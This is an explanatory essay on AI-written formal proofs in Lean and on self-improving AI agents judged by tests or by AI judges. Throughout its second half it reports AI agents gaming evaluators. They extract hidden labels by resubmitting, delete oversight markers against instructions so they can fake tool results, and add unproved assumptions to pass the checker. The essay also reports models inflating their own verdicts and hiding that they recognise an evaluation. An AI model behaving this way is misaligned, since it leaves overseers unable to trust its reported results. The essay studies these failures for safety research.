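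Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but it had a large gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with another 1,221 pages. A further correction followed in 2008. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker) uses the classification to study the role of trust and consensus in mathematics. Both mattered a great deal here because each article in the proof relied on others that its readers were unlikely to have checked.

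In October 2026 Axiom Math announced a complete Lean version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines, or nearly 2,900 for each page of the original. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project followed the original proof and that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

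The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes two of them. One involved a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's own work, which states that two quantities are equal. The agents found a group for which one quantity is 1 but the equation requires it to be 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality corrected the lemma, but later steps had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the argument to cover the affected cases.

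The most serious error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps mathematicians identify a whole group from part of its internal structure. Walter relied on the claim that a certain operation, applied to any group in a particular family, leads only to simple groups in the same family. The proof stood for 40 years, until the agents tried to formalize this claim and found that the group PSL₂(49) leads to PSL₂(7), which is not in the family. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that, despite the error, the theorem and the classification that depends on it are true.

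Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians behind the classification. Ideas Solomon had published in 1976 suggested another route, and the agents proved a new theorem to complete it. The team later found a shorter route that didn't need the new theorem.

An honest reader could take Walter's claim for a routine detail and move on, but the agents had to prove it before Lean would accept the next step, and a false claim has no proof. All 34 problems turned out to be repairable. These were honest errors by authors who understood their subject, and decades of use would probably have exposed a false theorem. A proof that training has shaped to satisfy a grader has neither safeguard, so its gaps may not be repairable.

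### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Axiom's agents ran into this early on, when several tasks that looked finished turned out to rest on unproved assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on them. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a lorry can safely cross a bridge by assuming that the piers are strong enough. The derivation is valid, but it assumes the hard part. The agents had to produce something that Lean accepted, and adding an assumption was an easy way to do that. A formal checker therefore doesn't eliminate reward hacking if the model can influence what it has to prove.

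People have to read the final statement and the definitions behind it. For the classification, they need to confirm that "simple group" and each entry on the list mean what mathematicians mean by them. Axiom describes the review status in its public repository as a self-assessment, so outside mathematicians still need to do this check. It is far less work than reading the proof, but it can require expertise. OpenAI's October 2026 proof shows that Yang–Mills theory, a framework for particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It has about a million lines of Lean and a 1,147-page written version. Five physicists checked that the formal version matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

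A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that a paper published alongside it is correct. OpenAI described its Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, as a formalization of the results in its paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the code isn't a faithful translation, so the formal check doesn't cover the written argument. The code often places stronger conditions than the paper does on how fast certain functions can change. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is secure either way, but the mismatch matters to mathematicians who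 want to learn the method, because they have to study the paper.

### Added axioms and bugs in the kernel

A formal proof can also depend on something nobody has proved. Lean lets authors declare new axioms, and a false one can make any statement provable. Its placeholder "sorry" lets an author postpone a proof and continue. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from earlier results. Axiom's final theorem uses only Lean's standard axioms and no placeholders. Lean's package index describes a tool called Comparator that automates this check by rejecting a submitted proof if any part of it refers to an axiom outside a permitted list.

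Bugs in the kernel are rarer and harder to guard against. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and free of placeholders. The conjecture says that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1 eventually gives 1. The disproof was invalid because it exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

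The usual defence is to run a proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in two of them. This works well against accidental errors, but Kumar showed that it is weaker against someone searching for bugs to exploit. *The Lean Language Reference* (Lean, 2026) notes that an independent checker called nanoda didn't share the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and that Kumar could write a proof that exploited both. Comparator didn't stop the attack either.

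Reviewers, including Claude, could see that the Collatz "proof" was cheating once they looked at it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a bet on whether, within a year, a false formal proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. A proof of 17 million lines would have far more room to hide an exploit than Kumar's did. But each kernel bug is a specific defect in a small program, and fixing it closes that route for every later proof, whereas there is no such fix for a grader's preference for confident writing.

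### Why the hidden flaw can't stay hidden

An obfuscated argument works in a debate because the opponent has to find the flaw. Formal checking instead requires the author to prove each claim. A claim without a proof counts as a failure, so nobody has to know which claim is false.

In the debate about RSA-2048, the dishonest debater would have to prove in Lean that each range contains no prime factor. No such proof exists for the range that does contain one, so the argument would remain incomplete, even though no one knows where the factor is. The argument tree with one false leaf among 1,024 would also remain incomplete, because the kernel checks every leaf.

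Debate protocols try to avoid such an exhaustive check because people would have to make the judgements. In mathematics, AI agents now write proofs and a machine checks them. *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, in The Next Web, estimates that the output for Anthropic's 11-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem would have cost about $300,000 at public prices. Axiom's agents produced code faster than Lean could recheck it, so engineers had to add shared storage for finished results and run checks in parallel. But the work of checking grows roughly with the length of the proof and needs no human judgement at any step.

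A flaw can still be hidden in the definitions used in a formal proof, where a person has to notice it. Usually only a few definitions matter for the final statement, and Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one line. Formal proof checking doesn't help when nobody can write a formal statement of the claim, such as the claim that a drug trial was well designed or that a research plan is sound.

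## Choosing improved AI systems by tests or by an AI's own judgment

A formal checker can verify that a proof is valid, but developers rarely have a proof that a change improves an AI system. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, an AI system that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Nobody can do this for real systems, because the effect of a new tool or training method depends on the model and its tasks. Developers instead try the change and test the result, or ask an AI system to judge it. Increasingly, AI systems also propose the changes, to themselves or to a successor.

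### How the loop works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite itself. The agent consists of a fixed language model and the program around it, which supplies the model's instructions and tools. The agent can change only the program. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
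2. That agent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the selection tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of software repairs, up from 20% for the first agent. In a second run, on 50 tasks from a collection called Polyglot, the success rate rose from 14% to 38%. On the whole of Polyglot, the same agent solved only 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. Chance could explain the drop from 38% to 30.7%, since an agent that solves 31% of tasks in the long run would score 38% or more on 50 of them roughly one time in six, and the search chose from dozens of agents. But most of the gain was real, since even the agent selected on SWE-bench, which was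 not tested on Polyglot during the search, solved 28.9% of it.

Such a loop can outpace human engineers only if reliably judging a new version takes less work than producing a better one. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. This advantage must also hold up under repeated selection, because later versions build on earlier ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread through the whole population. As real improvements become harder to find, false acceptances make up a larger share of the versions that pass, as they do when a user resamples answers to a hard question, and the score can then keep rising after real progress has stopped.

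### A hidden grade that held up

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a loop, AIDE², to resist this. AIDE² rewrites an agent that does machine-learning and programming research on a fixed budget. The agent sees a public score while it works, but AIDE² grades its final solutions on data the agent never sees. It keeps a rewrite only if the average hidden grade beats the previous best. In eight days, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

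The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. If 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by chance, we would still expect about four to beat every earlier grade. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used for selection. One was on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. The final agent beat the original on all four, and matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

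The researchers also measured reward hacking on a new kind of task, speeding up small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs to see how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent hacked the reward in 21 of 38 cases (55%) and the final agent in 12 (32%). The drop is encouraging, but its size is uncertain with so few cases.

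It remains unclear whether improved agents are better at making further improvements. When Srikanth and colleagues had an improved agent propose rewrites, three runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent proposed them. Improvements to other systems have transferred less well. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tested 24 self-improved versions of research agents on 20 new tasks. Overall performance changed by between −3.34% and +2.62%, and half of the versions got worse.

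### Candidates that exploited the evaluator

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, records in unusual detail how a search can find an evaluator's weaknesses. The researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training closed. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a strong model that reaches 70% scores 0.5. The agents ran their own experiments and sent predictions to a server, which held the correct labels and returned only the score.

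Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They never saw the test labels, but they could submit as many predictions as they liked and so use the test to guide their search. Performance on other kinds of data was a fairer measure. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the winning method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. The team also took a method that had scored 0.78 in the search and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise, though the team suspects that it adapted the method poorly.

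Some of the agents' high scores, especially on mathematics and code, had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs they were supposed to judge by other means.
- Agents extracted hidden labels by changing a single prediction and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new prediction was right.
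- In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. The team detected and disqualified the entries that used exploits. Held-out tests on harder problems would not have been enough, because they expose only the shortcuts that fail on those problems, and some still worked.

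The *Darwin Gödel Machine* team found a simpler exploit when it tried to stop agents from inventing results for tools they hadn't run. The agent's program added special markers whenever it used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text meant the result was invented. After two rewrites, one agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 while still inventing results. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The checking code was hidden from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues found that such exploits were more common when agents could see it.

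A larger search is more likely to find an exploit. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search methods forty times each on a task that rewards programs for scheduling transactions so that they finish quickly. The best program that scheduled all 300 transactions scored 4,386. Another scheduled only 3 and scored 21,277, because the validity check did not detect missing transactions. The search method that produced this program found the exploit in only two of its forty runs. A sample of three runs, the most that such studies usually report, would have included the exploit about 15% of the time. The score of 21,277 was implausibly high, which revealed the exploit, but the second-highest-scoring program had dropped only about 45 transactions and scored a plausible 4,973.

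One remedy is to have a separate AI agent read each candidate's code before it can become a parent, but the reviewer can miss an exploit. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested how well language models could detect reward hacking in complete records of AI research, and every model missed some cases.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Many tasks have no score, so a developer may ask the model to judge itself. The simplest method is to reward agreement among the model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and its accuracy on new problems roughly doubled. But on the largest problem set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and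 then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which guarantees agreement. A small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop training.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write several answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and judge them without access to the answer key. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely. Over two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share whose final answer matched the key stayed at about 20%. In a control run that used the key as the reward, accuracy rose slightly and the model's verdicts did not become inflated.

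Other judges, which had played no part in training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

Requiring agreement between three model families therefore didn't solve the problem. With these error rates, all three judges would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training even if their errors had been independent. Most of the failure came from each judge being easy to fool, and a smaller part came from the judges being fooled by the same answers.

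The judge, Qwen3-4B, can solve 93% of these problems on its own, but it tended to accept the answer it was shown. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers, and using these verdicts as the reward prevented the inflation. But a judge that solves every problem again loses the checking advantage. The method also needs a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, it helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse.

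Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. In a run that allowed reasoning, the model started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between its verdicts and the truth was only about 9 percentage points after training. The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so self-judgment is riskiest on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. It can work well on other tasks. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a small model trained on its own verdicts about medical and scientific questions did nearly as well as it did when trained with much larger judges.

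### Training a successor

In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude try to correct ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. For each, Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. Anthropic withheld other benchmarks from Claude, rejected methods that harmed the model's general abilities, and had a monitoring agent read each method before it was used. For all ten failures, the best methods also worked on the withheld benchmarks and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

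Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Of these cases, this one is the closest to an AI system selecting its successor, though people still chose the benchmarks and the rules.

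Opus 4.8 also read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic thinks it caught most attempts, because the agents still tend to mention them in their reasoning. Anthropic also notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. It did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect developers to use current models to supply the reward for training the next generation, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words or word fragments, far too many for a person to judge quickly. In their plan, people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. They also suspect that strong optimization will exploit the errors of any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something prevents it. In their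 mathematics experiments, the critic prevented this exploitation.

### What a developer can measure

Developers can check some improvements with little reliance on anyone's judgment, by timing a program, measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or running a proof through a formal checker. These measurements still need care. The graphics-chip programs in the AIDE² study were faster in isolation, but much of the gain could disappear in a real training run. Loss on unseen text is informative only if the text is new to the model. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which has agents train other models, describes an agent that repeatedly trained on a dataset labelled "train" that contained the test questions. The agent had told itself to avoid test data but often failed to recognise that the test questions were in the dataset.

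By contrast, every score for research quality, honesty or safety is a proxy for somebody's judgment. A model can predict text better than its predecessor and be no more honest. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem because it had a single objective score, and says that most alignment problems are much less neat. Anthropic also suggests that if AI systems can produce many ideas, evaluating them may become the bottleneck in alignment research. A self-improvement loop would then make the fastest progress on whatever is easy to measure, and its effect on everything else would be largely unknown.

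### Whether outside checks can catch inherited errors

The optimistic view is that an imperfect evaluator is good enough for selection if its errors are found before they accumulate. The record so far supports this. The exploits described above came to light through ordinary checks: scoring against a hidden answer key, testing on a new dataset, reading the code, and running the same search more times. Gains have also carried over to tasks not used in selection. A developer can keep some tests out of the loop, replace evaluators before candidates adapt to them, and learn from deployment, where users bring problems that no test designer imagined and soon notice if a model only looked better.

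A developer can even leave test scores out of the improvement process. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent rewrote itself without receiving test scores, so it could not tailor its changes to them. The only checks were that each new version was valid and would run. The agent's success rate on a set of difficult software repairs rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, close to the 86.7% and 88.3% of two methods that used test scores for selection.

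On the pessimistic view, these safeguards work only if their errors differ from those of the system under test. Suppose a model misclassifies a certain kind of unsafe plan as safe. It rewards such plans in its successor, which learns the same error and later judges the next model. Held-out tests miss the error if the same models wrote or graded them, and a new evaluator misses it if it was trained on similar data. Zhou's results show that even judges from other companies can accept errors that one model learned to make. When a model judges itself, the standard can also change, because training changes the judge along with the model, as *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) points out.

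A capable candidate may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The UK's AI Security Institute ran these tests, and Anthropic published the results alongside the model.

The optimists have the better evidence where results can be measured directly, since a program that fails to run or a wrong number exposes an error no matter how many models share it. There is much less evidence for honesty and safety, and the documented cases include only errors that somebody found, so they can't show how many were missed. Deployment would reveal some of those, but slowly. A flaw that does harm only in rare situations might take years to appear, and by then the flawed model may have helped train several successors.
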